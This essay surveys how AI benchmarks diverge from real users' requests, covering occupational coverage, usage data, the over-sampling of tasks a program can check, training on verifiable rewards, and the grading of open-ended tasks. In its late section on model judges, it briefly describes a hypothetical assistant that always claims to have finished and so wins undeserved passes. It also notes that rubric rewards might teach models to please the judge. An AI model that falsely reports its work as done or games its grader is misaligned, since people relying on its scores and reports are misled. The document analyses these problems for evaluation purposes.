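Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the domain classification and 85.4% of the skill classification. These percentages match counts of broad categories, 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 skills, even though Wang and colleagues define coverage as the share of paths from the broadest level of a classification to the most specific, which in the domain classification consists of thousands of tasks. Each benchmark's domain figure is also a whole number of 23rds, and all but three of the skill figures are whole numbers of 41sts. The other three are whole numbers of ninths, which matches the nine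 skill categories one level up. So one example about a paralegal's work seems to be enough to count all legal work as covered.

Adding more tasks does little to broaden a benchmark's coverage. WebShop's 12,251 shopping tasks cover 8.7% of the domains, or two families. The 220 GDPval tasks in the study cover 47.8% of the domains and 58.5% of the skills, the most of any benchmark.

Examples are spread much less evenly across occupations than the coverage figures suggest. Computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment, dominates. Management has 1.4% of the examples, legal work 0.3%, and architecture and engineering 0.7%, yet all three count as covered. Their small shares aren't explained by the work being physical, since a language model classified 88% of management work, 70% of legal work, and 71% of architecture and engineering work as digital. Wang and colleagues suspect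 that developers favour work that is easy to specify and check.

They give those three percentages as shares of 19,179 examples, nearly twice as many as they sampled. An example can belong to several domains, so the larger number probably counts it once for each. Legal work has about 58 of these entries, few enough that labelling errors could change its share substantially. A small share is also evidence of neglect only if it is small relative to how much of that work people do. Far fewer people work in law than in management, so the evidence of neglect is stronger for management.

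The two skills that benchmarks test most are getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues estimate that these account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, after weighting each occupation's workers by how important the skill is to the job. (A figure caption gives the combined share as under 5%, which does not match.) An equal split among 41 skills would give each one 2.4%, so almost any skill would look small by this measure. A more notable finding is that benchmarks do little to test interaction with other people, a whole group of skills that most jobs require.

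### Whether employment is the right yardstick

An assistant's users are not a cross-section of the workforce, and much of what they want is unrelated to work. A benchmark that matched US employment exactly would give a lot of weight to cooking, driving and lifting, which a language model can't do. Wang and colleagues partly address this by estimating how much of each occupation's work is digital. An occupation family with 10% of employment and 20% digital work would then get a weight of 2, and one with 5% of employment and 88% digital work would get 4.4. These weights still don't reflect how often people would ask for help.

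Employment data is better suited to showing what developers have ignored, including work that doesn't appear in usage records. If managers do mostly digital work and almost no benchmark contains management tasks, that is a good reason to write some, regardless of what managers currently ask AI assistants to do.

The emphasis on coding can be defended on the grounds that software can do work in many other domains, so better coding could help accountants and lawyers too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that general software benchmarks miss what is specific to those domains. Writing a program to add up a year's deductible expenses requires both coding skill and knowledge of which expenses are deductible, and a coding benchmark tests only the coding skill. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with different labels often rank models similarly, which gives some support for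 using coding benchmarks to choose between models, but not for using them to predict how often an assistant gets the deductions right.

### What people ask assistants for

Usage data make the emphasis on computing look less extreme. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, started from a survey of Danish workers and grouped the tasks that ChatGPT could speed up into six capabilities. They applied these capabilities to more than four million requests to Claude that Anthropic had matched to O*NET tasks. They labelled the 100 most common tasks by hand, and these made up just over half of the requests.

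They also looked for benchmarks of each capability, first in the reports that seven AI companies publish with their models and then more widely.

| Capability | Share of use | Scaled to total 100% | Where they found benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | 34.9% | Companies' reports |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | 31.5% | Nowhere |
| Generation (drafting and ideas) | 25.5% | 13.7% | Wider search |
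| Information retrieval | 16.6% | 8.9% | Companies' reports |
| Summarization | 16.6% | 8.9% | Companies' reports |
| Data structuring, such as reformatting references | 4.0% | 2.1% | Nowhere |

The shares of use add up to 186.7% because one task can need several capabilities. A developer who wants shares u_k has to divide each task's weight among its labels. The third column approximates this by scaling the totals down.

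Some of the large gap for reviewing work comes from the labelling. Miller and Tang allowed a user's task to have several capabilities. For example, they counted correcting errors in existing software as both technical assistance and reviewing work. But they assigned each benchmark only to the capability it tests most directly, so SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix reported problems in real software projects, counts only as technical assistance, even though it closely resembles their example. Using the same rule for tasks and benchmarks would have made the gap smaller, but probably would not have eliminated it, because few benchmarks ask a model to comment on the tone of an email.

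These figures describe requests to one company's assistant, and half of those requests are outside the 100 tasks. Miller and Tang also cite a survey in which 88% of the employees who use AI at work have non-technical jobs. They suggest programmers account for so much of the total because each one sends many messages in a row. Counting each user once could produce a very different table.

Shen and Guestrin studied creative composition, the kind of request least like the tasks in coding benchmarks. They use the term for requests to produce something new within given constraints, with no single correct answer. These include fiction, but also cover letters, condolence messages, product names and advice on a personal problem. Shen and Guestrin collected four estimates of how common such requests are.

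| Source of the requests | Categories included | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clio, Anthropic's analysis of Claude use | Content creation, business strategy, academic writing, education and careers | 28.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Language and content creation | 35.4% |
| InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model | Generation and brainstorming | 57.5% |
| WildChat-1M | Assisting or creative writing | 61.9% |

The range from 28% to 62% reflects both different users and different definitions. For example, the LMSYS category includes translation and summaries, and the Clio figure includes business operations. Definitions alone can change the figure substantially. Shen and Guestrin mention a second analysis of WildChat that put creative composition at almost 30% of requests, about half the figure in the table for the same log. A developer who took u_k from one of these published figures could therefore be off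 by a factor of two before labelling any tasks.

To find more specific categories, they started from the two million conversations in WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They kept only the first message of each conversation and removed duplicates, non-English messages and very short ones. They then sorted the rest into 100 clusters and took the 43 in which at least 30% of the messages contained words associated with creative work. They read 100 messages from each and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to summarise every cluster in case they had missed anything.

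Shen and Guestrin identified ten themes and compared them with existing benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks they found were for fiction, often at a professional writer's level. They found little or nothing for emails, cover letters, performance reviews or condolence messages. They did not count how often each theme occurred, because a few heavy users distort the totals. One person's requests for fan fiction outnumbered all the requests that mentioned a résumé. Their study therefore identifies types of request that benchmarks omit, but does not show how much weight each one deserves.

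### Topic and task type within one subject

A benchmark can cover the right subject but test the wrong kinds of task. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared 6,070 real requests about climate change with 3,083 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. The requests came from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and a French climate chatbot. A language model labelled each item by topic, intent (what the person wanted) and expected form of answer.

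Each item could have up to three labels of each sort, in order of relevance. With three labels, the first received 3/6 of the item's weight, the second 2/6 and the third 1/6. Liu and colleagues applied this rule to both the requests and the benchmark, so the shares for each add up to 100%.

Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points larger than its share of the real requests. The total variation distance D cannot be smaller than the difference in any one category, so D is at least 0.63. The benchmark had almost nothing on climate policy or the energy transition, which users asked about often. Looking up facts made up 60% of the benchmark, roughly 40 points more than its share of the real requests. Users more often wanted advice or help with practical writing such as emails and reports. They also tended to need paragraphs or lists, while the benchmark mostly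 called for a value, a short statement or a multiple-choice answer.

Liu and colleagues then compared only the items about atmospheric science, and the differences in intent and form remained. Reweighting the benchmark by topic would not make it representative, because it has too few tasks in which someone wants advice or a draft, whatever the topic.

They measured the similarity between datasets with the cosine between their lists of category shares, which is 1 when the lists are identical and 0 when they have no category in common. The three sources of real requests scored between 0.94 and 0.98 with each other on topic. Datasets can score almost as high even when their shares differ considerably. For example, if a benchmark's shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the users' are 50%, 20% and 30%, the cosine is 0.93, although a fifth of the benchmark's weight would have to move to a different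 category to match the users' shares.

Six people checked the labels on 150 items, 50 each. After Liu and colleagues merged the labels into broader categories, agreement was moderate for topics (a kappa of 0.594) and better for answer forms (0.735). Agreement on the 25 detailed topics was probably lower, but a gap of 63 points is too large to come from labelling errors. ClimaQA tests graduate-level climate science, as intended, but the mismatch matters when someone uses its score to measure how well an assistant answers the public.

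Liu and colleagues also suggest that developers who have no chat logs use forum questions instead. Questions from four climate forums on Reddit had a topic similarity of at least 0.85 with the requests to assistants. The intents matched less well, because people ask general-purpose assistants to write things for them but rarely ask forums to do so. Forum questions can therefore help to set the shares of topics, but not of task types.

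Benchmarks for people who track their own health have a similar gap. In *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026) examined eight of them using a model from earlier research, in which people decide what to track, collect the data, bring it together, reflect on it and act on it. The benchmarks mostly test data analysis and cover little of the earlier stages. For example, they represent users who want to compare last week's sleep with the week before better than users who want to know what to start recording.

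That study's count of 53,587 tasks should be read with care because it equals the combined size of the six benchmarks whose tasks are public. It includes all 5,000 tasks in HealthBench, a broad medical benchmark, though Mirhosseini and Sefidgar found that few of those involve data people have tracked themselves.

### Looking inside benchmarks

Any classification can hide gaps within its categories. A benchmark task labelled "coding" could be in Python or Go, and a user who needs Go can't tell from the label. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this problem, covering about 70,000 examples from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. The user describes a need in ordinary words, and a language model writes three test questions for it. The tool turns these questions into embeddings and finds the nearest benchmark examples. A model judge then removes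 clearly irrelevant results.

For the request "write a function in Python", the judge rated 86.7% of the retrieved examples as relevant. The figure was 74.1% for C++, 47.8% for Rust, 34.6% for JavaScript, 28.6% for Java and 10.0% for Go. These are shares of the search results, not of the benchmarks. A search that returns 20 examples scores 85% if 17 are relevant, whether the collection holds 17 relevant examples or 17,000. A low figure is therefore a useful warning of a gap, but a high one doesn't measure how common the task is in the benchmarks.

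Ten practitioners checked the tool by making 4,260 judgements on 71 other needs. Their average ratings were mostly close to the model judge's, but for one group of needs, which Diddee and colleagues had matched to existing benchmarks, the practitioners gave an average relevance of 0.58 and the judge gave 0.88. Agreement among the practitioners was also low (kappas from 0.10 to 0.29), mainly because they differed on whether an example was fully or only partly relevant. For the programming languages, Diddee and colleagues relied on the judge alone.

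They also tested whether models rank in the same order on different examples about the same subject. For questions about Hinduism, models at the top on a multiple-choice task could fall almost to the bottom when they had to complete a passage. A developer who fills a gap in a topic with whatever examples the search returns may therefore change the task type, which can change the ranking.

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) takes its categories from a language model's internal activity. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. An automatic method describes each feature, which ideally responds to one concept.

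One way to measure coverage is to run a benchmark's text through the model and add up how strongly each feature responds, adjusting for the length of each item. Each feature's total is then divided by the average across all features. If four features have totals of 6, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 2 and the coverage scores are 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The zero means that the fourth feature's concept is missing from the benchmark. This method requires no hand labelling and uses the same categories for every benchmark.

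In an analysis using the model Llama 3.1 8B, 314 concepts (about 1%) were missing from all ten benchmarks of facts, mathematics, reasoning and ethics. Several concerned the assistant's own conduct, such as explaining why it needs more information. Their absence may reflect the method as much as the benchmarks, because the coverage score uses the model's input, and an assistant's explanations would normally appear in its output. The results for SWE-bench are easier to confirm. Compilers and computer security were among its least represented concepts, and none of the twelve software projects it draws on is a compiler or a security tool.

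The method can find only concepts that the model represents. Most concepts missing from a benchmark are harmless omissions, since a model judge rated no more than 34.5% of the Llama features as relevant to any one benchmark. A low score shows that a concept is rare in the benchmark, but the calculation includes no user data, so it can't show whether the concept is rarer there than in users' requests.

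Developers can also classify agent tasks by the tools they require. For a corrected version of τ²-bench, *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) recorded the order in which each task's reference solution uses tools. In the 50 airline tasks, a few tools accounted for much of the tool use.

Keren and colleagues measured, among other things, the share of tool combinations that are distinct. Suppose two tasks both require finding a booking, cancelling it and issuing a refund, and a third requires finding a booking and changing a seat. The three tasks contain five pairs of consecutive steps, of which three are distinct, so the ratio is 0.6. They averaged this ratio over combinations of two to six steps.

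They then created new tasks by starting from the tools. A statistical model generated thousands of plausible tool sequences, a clustering method selected a varied subset, and a language model wrote a customer request and a database to fit each sequence. The share of distinct tool combinations rose by up to 111%, and the evenness of tool use, measured by entropy, rose by 35%.

Scores fell sharply on the new tasks. With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 82% to 56% on airline tasks, from 87% to 55% in retail and from 94% to 61% in telecoms. But besides widening coverage, Keren and colleagues made the customers vaguer and less cooperative and added misleading records to the databases. In a separate comparison on airline and retail tasks, the changes to customers and databases alone cut success rates by 36% to 55% when Gemini 3 Pro made them. The lower scores therefore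 do not show that agents struggle with unfamiliar combinations of tools.

Skewed tool use isn't necessarily a flaw either. Suppose 60% of an airline's customers want to change a booking, 30% want to cancel one, and the other 10% are spread over eight rarer types of request. A benchmark with equal numbers of all ten types has full coverage, but its distance from the customers' mix of requests is 0.7. A benchmark with only changes and cancellations, in a 2:1 ratio, covers just 20% of the categories, but its distance is 0.1. The second benchmark gives a better estimate of how often the agent will succeed, but it can't reveal that the agent always fails at one of the rarer requests, such as travelling with a dog.

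## Checking whether easily verified tasks are over-sampled

The requests that benchmarks tend to miss, such as condolence messages, management work and advice on climate policy, have results that a program can't easily judge. If developers favour tasks that a program can mark, this could explain much of the mismatch between benchmarks and users' requests. Testing this explanation requires a way to describe how hard a result is to verify.

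### Degrees of verification

The methods in this table run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive. The examples are requests that a household might make.

| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | A program compares the answer with a stored one | "Which of these bills is the highest?" |
| Program test | A program runs the result and looks at what it does | "Write a script that sorts my photos by date" |
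| Final state | A program inspects files or accounts afterwards | "Move my dentist appointment to Friday at 10" |
| Rubric | A person or a model judge applies written criteria | "Write to the landlord about the heating" |
| Expert judgement | A specialist forms an opinion of the whole result | "Is this will clear enough?" |
| Later outcome | Someone waits to see what happens | "Help me choose a school for my son" |

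Easily verified tasks are the ones in the top three rows, where a program can mark the result right or wrong.

Many requests can be checked in more than one way. If a tenant asks for a letter to the landlord about broken heating, a program can confirm that the letter exists and has the right address. A model judge can apply a rubric to its tone and contents, and the tenant will know in a few weeks whether the heating works. The program's check is the easiest to run but covers the least. A request should count as easily verified only if the program's check is enough to establish whether the user got what they wanted.

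A task that is easy to verify isn't necessarily easy to do or clearly specified. A hard sudoku takes an hour to solve and a second to check. Almost anyone can write a birthday message, but no program can judge it. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), which draws on experience with Terminal-Bench, lists verifiable, well-specified and difficult as separate requirements for a task. As a rough guide, a task is well specified if two experts who read it would write tests that accept the same solutions. A forecast of next winter's heating bill is well specified, but nobody can check it until spring. "Move my appointment to the usual time" doesn't say what the usual time is, but a program can check the calendar once the developer has decided.

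### How a filter changes the mix

Suppose a program could check 30% of users' requests. A developer draws requests at random, tries to turn each one into a task, and discards it if there is no usable check. This keeps 80% of the requests a program could check and 10% of the rest, those for which someone can write a workable rubric. Out of 100 requests, 24 of the first kind and 7 of the second remain, so a program can check about 77% of the benchmark (24/31). The total variation distance from the users' mix is 0.47, although the developer didn't intend to avoid open-ended requests.

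The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of checkable tasks for every task that is not checkable:

odds in the benchmark = odds among users × (share of checkable requests kept ÷ share of other requests kept)

In the example, this is 3/7 × 8 = 24/7. Only the ratio of the two survival rates matters. A strict filter that keeps 8% and 1% produces the same mix as a lenient one that keeps 80% and 10%, so the number of requests a filter removes does not measure its bias.

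When a developer applies several filters, their ratios multiply. Suppose reviewers discard tasks on which two graders disagree, trial runs eliminate tasks whose grades vary between runs, and a deadline rules out tasks whose graders take too long to build. If each step keeps checkable tasks twice as often as the others, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the benchmark again ends up 77% checkable, even though each step would look reasonable to the person in charge of it.

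### Two funnels from real use

RealReplicaBench, an August 2026 benchmark of online trade, comes from the team behind Accio Work, Alibaba's agent for merchants. According to *拒绝「差不多」，电商模型测评迎来「最严厉的父亲」* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the team started with about 1.6 million complete conversations and narrowed them to 200,000 records of commercial work, then to about 2,000 valuable workflows. It reduced these to 107 tasks by asking whether someone could reproduce each workflow and whether its result was decidable. The blogger 数字生命卡兹克 describes this last step the same way in *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*.

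Alibaba.com's president confirms most of these numbers in *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?* (Zhang, 2026), which mentions the 1.6 million conversations, the 200,000 records and the 107 tasks. It calls the benchmark CommerceAgentBench and doesn't describe the final selection, so the evidence for the rule about decidable results comes only from the two Chinese articles.

The last step kept about 5% of the workflows. The published figures give the size of each stage but not the share that a program could check, so we can't tell how much this step changed the mix. That share is 100% for the final tasks, because programs grade them. If it was already 90% among the 2,000 workflows, the filter did little harm, but if it was 40%, the filter removed most of the work that merchants wanted done. A high share is plausible because much commercial work ends in a listing, a booking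 or a payment, but bargaining with a supplier or deciding what to sell next year has no single correct final state.

A developer can also narrow a task while keeping it in the benchmark. In one RealReplicaBench task, a purchasing manager returns to about 300 emails. The agent has to piece together an order from requirements spread over ten of them and find the cheapest qualified supplier among 20. It must then label the winning quote, flag three fraudulent messages, draft a reply, schedule a meeting and deliver a summary in a fixed file format. A program makes 42 checks of the mailbox, draft, calendar and file. 数字生命卡兹克's examples of these checks include the address on the draft and the date of the meeting, but not whether the reply reads well. The task is difficult and realistic in many ways, but the fixed file format is probably more important for grading than it would be to a purchasing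 manager.

A more detailed funnel is available for RealClawBench, a benchmark based on sessions with the open-source agent OpenClaw. The sessions in *REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li et al., 2026) came from employees of one organisation, who used the agent for coding, file and data work.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Calls in the log | 450,766 |
| Sessions | 110,170 |
| Sessions with tools available | 76,155 |
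| Sessions left after removing automatic messages | 40,713 |
| Sessions with a clear, safe and distinct request | 6,995 |
| Sessions suitable for automatic scoring | 5,260 |
| Draft tasks | 414 |
| Final tasks | 281 |

The step that selected sessions for automatic scoring removed about a quarter of the remaining sessions. It dropped failed or unclear sessions with no verifiable final state, so it may also have removed requests that were too hard for the agent used at the time. Later, while building the graders, Lv and colleagues removed tasks that required subjective or aesthetic judgement. The funnel has no separate count for these tasks.

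They argue that the filtering barely changed the mix of tasks. They measured the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two mixes are identical and, in the units they used, 1 when the mixes have no category in common. Between the 76,155 sessions with tools and the final tasks, the divergence for task type was 0.0294. The step that selected sessions for automatic scoring contributed only 0.0001.

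This is evidence that a developer can filter for checkable tasks without losing whole task types. But it doesn't show whether easily verified tasks are over-sampled, because each of the five types (creating files, fixing code, querying data or code, running commands and building projects) contains both checkable and open-ended requests. Suppose half of all sessions create files, the other half fix code, and a program can check 40% of the results in each half. A filter that keeps only the checkable sessions leaves the split at 50–50 and the divergence at zero, but raises the checkable share from 40% to 100%.

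The result also depends on how the tasks are categorized. When Lv and colleagues compare the final tasks with the same 76,155 sessions using a different classification, the total variation distance is 0.271, which means about 27% of the benchmark's weight would have to move to other categories to match the sessions. RealClawBench was still closer to real use than the other benchmarks they compared, but it had an advantage because its tasks came from the same users.

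Some open-ended requests remain in the benchmark in a narrower form. Eighteen of the 281 tasks are to build a browser game in a single file, and six are to write an animation or video script. In one animation task that Lv and colleagues describe, the grader checks the script's location, syntax, required scenes and content, but not the quality of the animation. The task type matches the original session, but success now means a valid script rather than a good animation. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their graders can miss design quality, code maintainability, security, and partial but useful progress.

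### Tasks built around the check

Some developers first choose how to check the results, then write tasks that fit the check. In *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, simulated customers ask an agent for help with airline bookings and shop orders. The developers designed each task so that the company's rules and the customer's wishes allow only one final state of the database. A program can then compare the agent's final database with the expected one, avoiding what the developers call "subjective and noisy human judgments".

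This makes grading easy and repeatable, but it requires customers with unusually exact preferences. Several flights might suit a traveller who would accept any morning flight next week, so the developer has to add preferences until only one fits. An agent gets no credit for being good at helping people choose between acceptable options.

*τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can build another agent for a simulated client. Its developers write that they "trade realism for control by design". Every fact about the client's policies is in a document or known to the client, and the documents don't contradict each other. The developers argue that nobody could grade the work otherwise. They also acknowledge that requirements in real projects are often missing or inconsistent, and that noticing this is a part of the job they don't measure. The score is therefore not evidence of how well an agent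 would handle such projects.

Such qualifications can get lost when other researchers reuse a benchmark. *ReIn* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors in conversation, used a subset of τ-bench. The researchers removed tasks in which the correct actions only look something up, because these leave the database unchanged. They also removed tasks graded by searching the agent's reply for certain values. This suited their purpose, since they needed errors to have a measurable effect. But the subset therefore excludes customers who only want to know when a flight leaves, and a later study that used it would omit both kinds of task.

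### How strong the evidence is

These cases are good evidence that some developers select for tasks that are easy to check, because the developers say they do. They don't show how much this selection changes the mix of tasks, or how common it is among benchmarks.

Broader figures also suggest that easily verified tasks are over-sampled. Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, while Shen and Guestrin's estimates for requests with no single correct answer ranged from 28% to 62%. Subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless, because the first counts benchmarks, which may also use other metrics, and the others count requests.

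The evidence is weakest on why management and legal tasks are scarce. Wang and colleagues blame methodological convenience, but they infer this from which tasks benchmarks cover, since they did not label tasks by how easy they are to verify. Other explanations fit the same pattern. Benchmark developers are usually programmers and know what programming work looks like. Public code repositories supply free material, whereas law firms and managers keep their documents private. Companies that sell coding assistants also have a commercial reason to measure coding.

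Legal tasks can help separate these explanations because some are easy to check, such as working out a filing deadline or finding the clause that limits a tenant's liability. If developers choose tasks mainly for ease of checking, these tasks should be about as common in benchmarks, relative to demand, as easily checked coding tasks. If developers mostly write tasks about what they know, or can't get the documents, even easily checked legal tasks should be scarce.

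### An audit that would settle the matter

A direct test would label users' requests and benchmark tasks by the same standard.

1. Draw a random sample of requests from the target population, before any filtering, and a random sample of tasks from the benchmark.
2. Hide the graders, and remove details that a developer added only for grading, such as a required file format. The labellers should not be able to guess which sample an item comes from.
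3. Ask two people to choose independently, for each item, the cheapest method of verification that would settle whether the user got what they wanted.
4. Compare the share of easily verified items in the two samples, both overall and within each domain.
5. If records of the selection process exist, label a sample from each stage to find out where the share changes.

The samples can be fairly small. If the true shares are 30% and 77%, 200 items from each side would give the 47-point gap a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Labelling errors matter more. If the labellers misclassify 10% of the items of each kind, the measured gap would shrink to about 38 points, understating the skew.

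Comparing within domains matters because an overall skew can have two causes that need different remedies. Here is an invented audit of 1,000 requests and 1,000 tasks.

| | Users' requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, easily verified | 140 | 560 |
| Coding, other | 60 | 240 |
| Paperwork, easily verified | 160 | 40 |
| Paperwork, other | 640 | 160 |
| Total share easily verified | 30% | 60% |

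The share of easily verified tasks is twice as high in the benchmark as among users' tasks. But within each domain the shares match, at 70% for coding and 20% for paperwork. The entire skew therefore comes from having too much coding in the benchmark, and weighting the results by domain would remove it. If the domains had the right shares but 60% of the benchmark's paperwork tasks were easily verified, weighting by domain would not help. The developer would have to reweight by ease of verification within paperwork, or write more open-ended paperwork tasks if there were too few to give a reliable result.

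An outsider can do most of the audit with a public chat log and a public benchmark. Only the developer can do the fifth step when the original sessions are private, as they are for RealClawBench. The developer could label 200 sessions at each of the benchmark's later stages to see whether the share of checkable tasks stayed as stable as the mix of task types.

### Training on the same checks

The effect of a skewed benchmark could grow over time, because developers also use automatic checks to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This requires many easily obtained scores, so it suits the same tasks as an automatic benchmark.

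Some benchmark developers advertise this second use. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* has 50 tasks in which an agent must rebuild a program it can run but not read. Vetto recommends such tasks for reinforcement learning because their many automatic tests can reward partial progress. *REAL*, which has 112 tasks on copies of 11 popular websites, also offers its environment for generating training data. 爱范儿 reports that the RealReplicaBench team plans to use its tasks to improve training as well as to evaluate models.

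This could make a benchmark's score too high even if its mix of tasks doesn't change. In the earlier example, 77% of the benchmark's tasks are checkable, compared with 30% of users' requests. If an assistant starts with a success rate of 50% on both kinds of task, its benchmark score and its success rate for users are both 50%. If training then raises its success rate to 85% on checkable tasks and 60% on the rest, the benchmark score rises to 79%, but the success rate for users rises only to 67.5%. The benchmark score, which was accurate before training, is now about 12 points too high.

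It is hard to tell from published scores whether AI performance is improving faster on easily checked tasks than on others, but progress on them can be fast. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark from the software platform Replit in which agents build 17 web products through 241 feature requests. A browser agent runs 544 test plans on the finished products, and a build passes only if all of its plans pass. On the public products, the pass rate for a single attempt rose from 3% to 53% over three releases of one model family.

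But scores on more open-ended work have also risen quickly. On LifeVal, OpenAI's models went from 49.3% to 80.6% in nine months. That is a smaller rise in points than on ViBench, but the two benchmarks are scored differently. ViBench products have an average of 32 test plans each. If an agent passed each plan independently, an improvement from about 90% to 98% per plan would raise the share of fully working products from 3% to 53%. LifeVal averages partial rewards, so its scores can't jump in the same way.

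A fair comparison would run the same series of models on checkable and open-ended tasks drawn from the same users' requests, with one scoring rule and the same human graders throughout. The result is hard to predict. Skills learned from checkable tasks, such as reading all the files before acting, may carry over to open-ended ones. Developers can also use rubric grades as training rewards, which would reduce the advantage of checkable tasks but might teach models to please the judge.

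### The case for checkable tasks

Bercovich rejects tasks with subjective grading and wants the grader to be a program that almost always catches errors and accepts correct solutions. Running it hundreds of times should produce no failures. Bercovich also wants tasks to be realistic, meaning that someone gets paid to do them, and thinks most benchmarks would be better with fewer, better tasks. This is sensible advice for a benchmark that measures the limits of what models can do. Such a benchmark doesn't have to match anyone's mix of requests, but the failures it records need to be real.

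The case for using checkable tasks in a benchmark meant to represent users depends on how unreliable the alternative grader is. An unreliable grader can do more damage than a narrow sample, because scores from a grader that does no better than chance are useless however representative the tasks are. *VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark of interactive tasks in everyday applications, normally uses a model judge with a checklist of criteria, which gave a score of 20. Without the checklist, the judge gave 91, and its agreement with the correct verdicts fell from a kappa of 0.828 to 0.018, about chance level.

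Lv and colleagues' tests of model judges allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of error. A judge that saw only the agent's final output wrongly passed 21.0% of cases and wrongly failed 64.9%. A judge that also saw records of what the agent did wrongly passed 4.2% and wrongly failed 12.3%. If these are the error rates among unsuccessful and successful attempts, respectively, they can be applied to the assistant in the last example, which succeeds on 85% of checkable tasks and 60% of the others. Its true success rate on users' requests is 67.5%. In the last two rows of the table, a program grades the checkable 30% of requests without error, and the judge grades the other 70%.

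| Benchmark | Score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks only, perfect grader | 85% | +17.5 |
| Users' mix, judge sees only the output | 46% | −21 |
| Users' mix, judge also sees the evidence | 63.5% | −4 |

The bad judge does slightly more harm than leaving out the open-ended tasks, and the good one does much less. However, the good judge's evidence included the results of the program's checks, which don't exist for most open-ended tasks. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge of condolence messages would be equally accurate, and has to compare its verdicts with people's before relying on it.

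A judge can also reverse a ranking if it makes more mistakes about one assistant than another. Suppose assistant A succeeds on 40% of open-ended tasks and B on 50%. The judge passes every success, but it also passes 10% of B's failures and 40% of A's, because A always claims to have finished. A then scores 64% and B 55%. Such claims don't affect a database comparison, which is a strong reason to use program checks wherever they cover what the user wanted, and to apply them to the checkable parts of open-ended tasks.

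Another defence is that benchmark scores tend to correlate, so the best model on checkable tasks may well be the best on other tasks too. Desai and colleagues' correlations can't show whether this is true, because they include no benchmarks that needed human graders.

A correlation across many models also doesn't help much in choosing between the best ones. RealClawBench's 14 models scored between 42.7% and 65.8%, and the top two, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were less than a point apart. GPT-5.5 was about four points ahead at creating files, and Opus 4.7 was about four points ahead at querying data and code. With 57 tasks of one type and 88 of the other, those differences could be due to chance. Zhang reports that different models also led in different categories of Alibaba's benchmark, with one ahead in market research and another in claims settlement. With 107 tasks in seven categories,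 or about 15 in each, some changes of leader would be likely even among equally good models. These results show that a small difference in overall scores reveals little about a particular kind of work, but they don't refute the correlation argument.

A developer who has only checkable tasks can still make an accurate claim about them. In the running example, the claim would be that the assistant succeeds on 85% of the requests that a program can check. Those are 30% of all requests, so its overall success rate could be anywhere from 25.5% to 95.5%. If experts graded the assistant's work on just 50 randomly chosen open-ended requests, the developer could estimate the overall rate with a standard error of about 5 points, provided the experts' verdicts are reliable.

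## Grading tasks that have no single right answer

Many letters could persuade a landlord to repair the heating, and a benchmark developer can't list them all in advance. To grade one, the developer needs a standard that accepts any good letter, and a person or a model to apply it. The main options differ in cost and in the tasks they make testable.

| Method | Main cost | Tasks it makes testable |
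|---|---|---|
| Expert comparison, in which a specialist picks the better of two results | Specialists' time for every new assistant | Design, fiction, professional reports |
| Rubric marked by people | Writing the criteria, then people's time for every new assistant | Letters, plans, advice |
| Rubric marked by a model judge | Writing the criteria and checking the judge against people | The same tasks, in much larger numbers |
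| Check of cited sources | Fetching each page soon after the assistant finishes | Product searches, travel plans, research |

Experts can compare two results without written criteria, which helps with qualities that people recognise but find hard to define. GDPval relies on such comparisons. However, they show only which result is better, and the better one may still be unusable, such as a letter that is too rude to send.

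A rubric scores each result separately and shows where it fell short, but marking takes time. The medical benchmark HealthBench has 48,562 distinct criteria. At 30 seconds each, a person would need about 400 hours to mark one model's answers, so benchmarks of this size depend on models to do the marking.

Checking a cited page shows whether it supports a claim, but not whether the page is correct or the claim is useful. Developers therefore often combine methods. *SQBench* (Sun, 2026) used programs alone to grade 113 of 220 office and business tasks and added a model judge for the other 107. Of the 2,348 results that met every functional requirement, 4.8% still failed because of problems such as unverifiable citations.

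### EverydayBench: fixed criteria, open answers

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs, source checks and a rubric to grade 77 tasks from eight domains, including shopping, travel, health and software. It fixes the criteria for success in advance but leaves the answer open. In one task, the user wants to rent a studio, and the agent may recommend one to three properties from public listings. Two agents can recommend entirely different properties and both pass.

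At least three people prepared each task and had to agree at every step. They listed the conditions that an acceptable result must meet, an average of 7.6 per task. These include things a user would expect without asking. Someone moving from Florida to Minnesota, for example, needs advice on preparing for the cold. The developers then assigned each condition to one of three routes:

- **Program test.** A program checks whatever the submission alone can settle, such as arithmetic or file structure. In the studio task, it recalculates the monthly and move-in costs.
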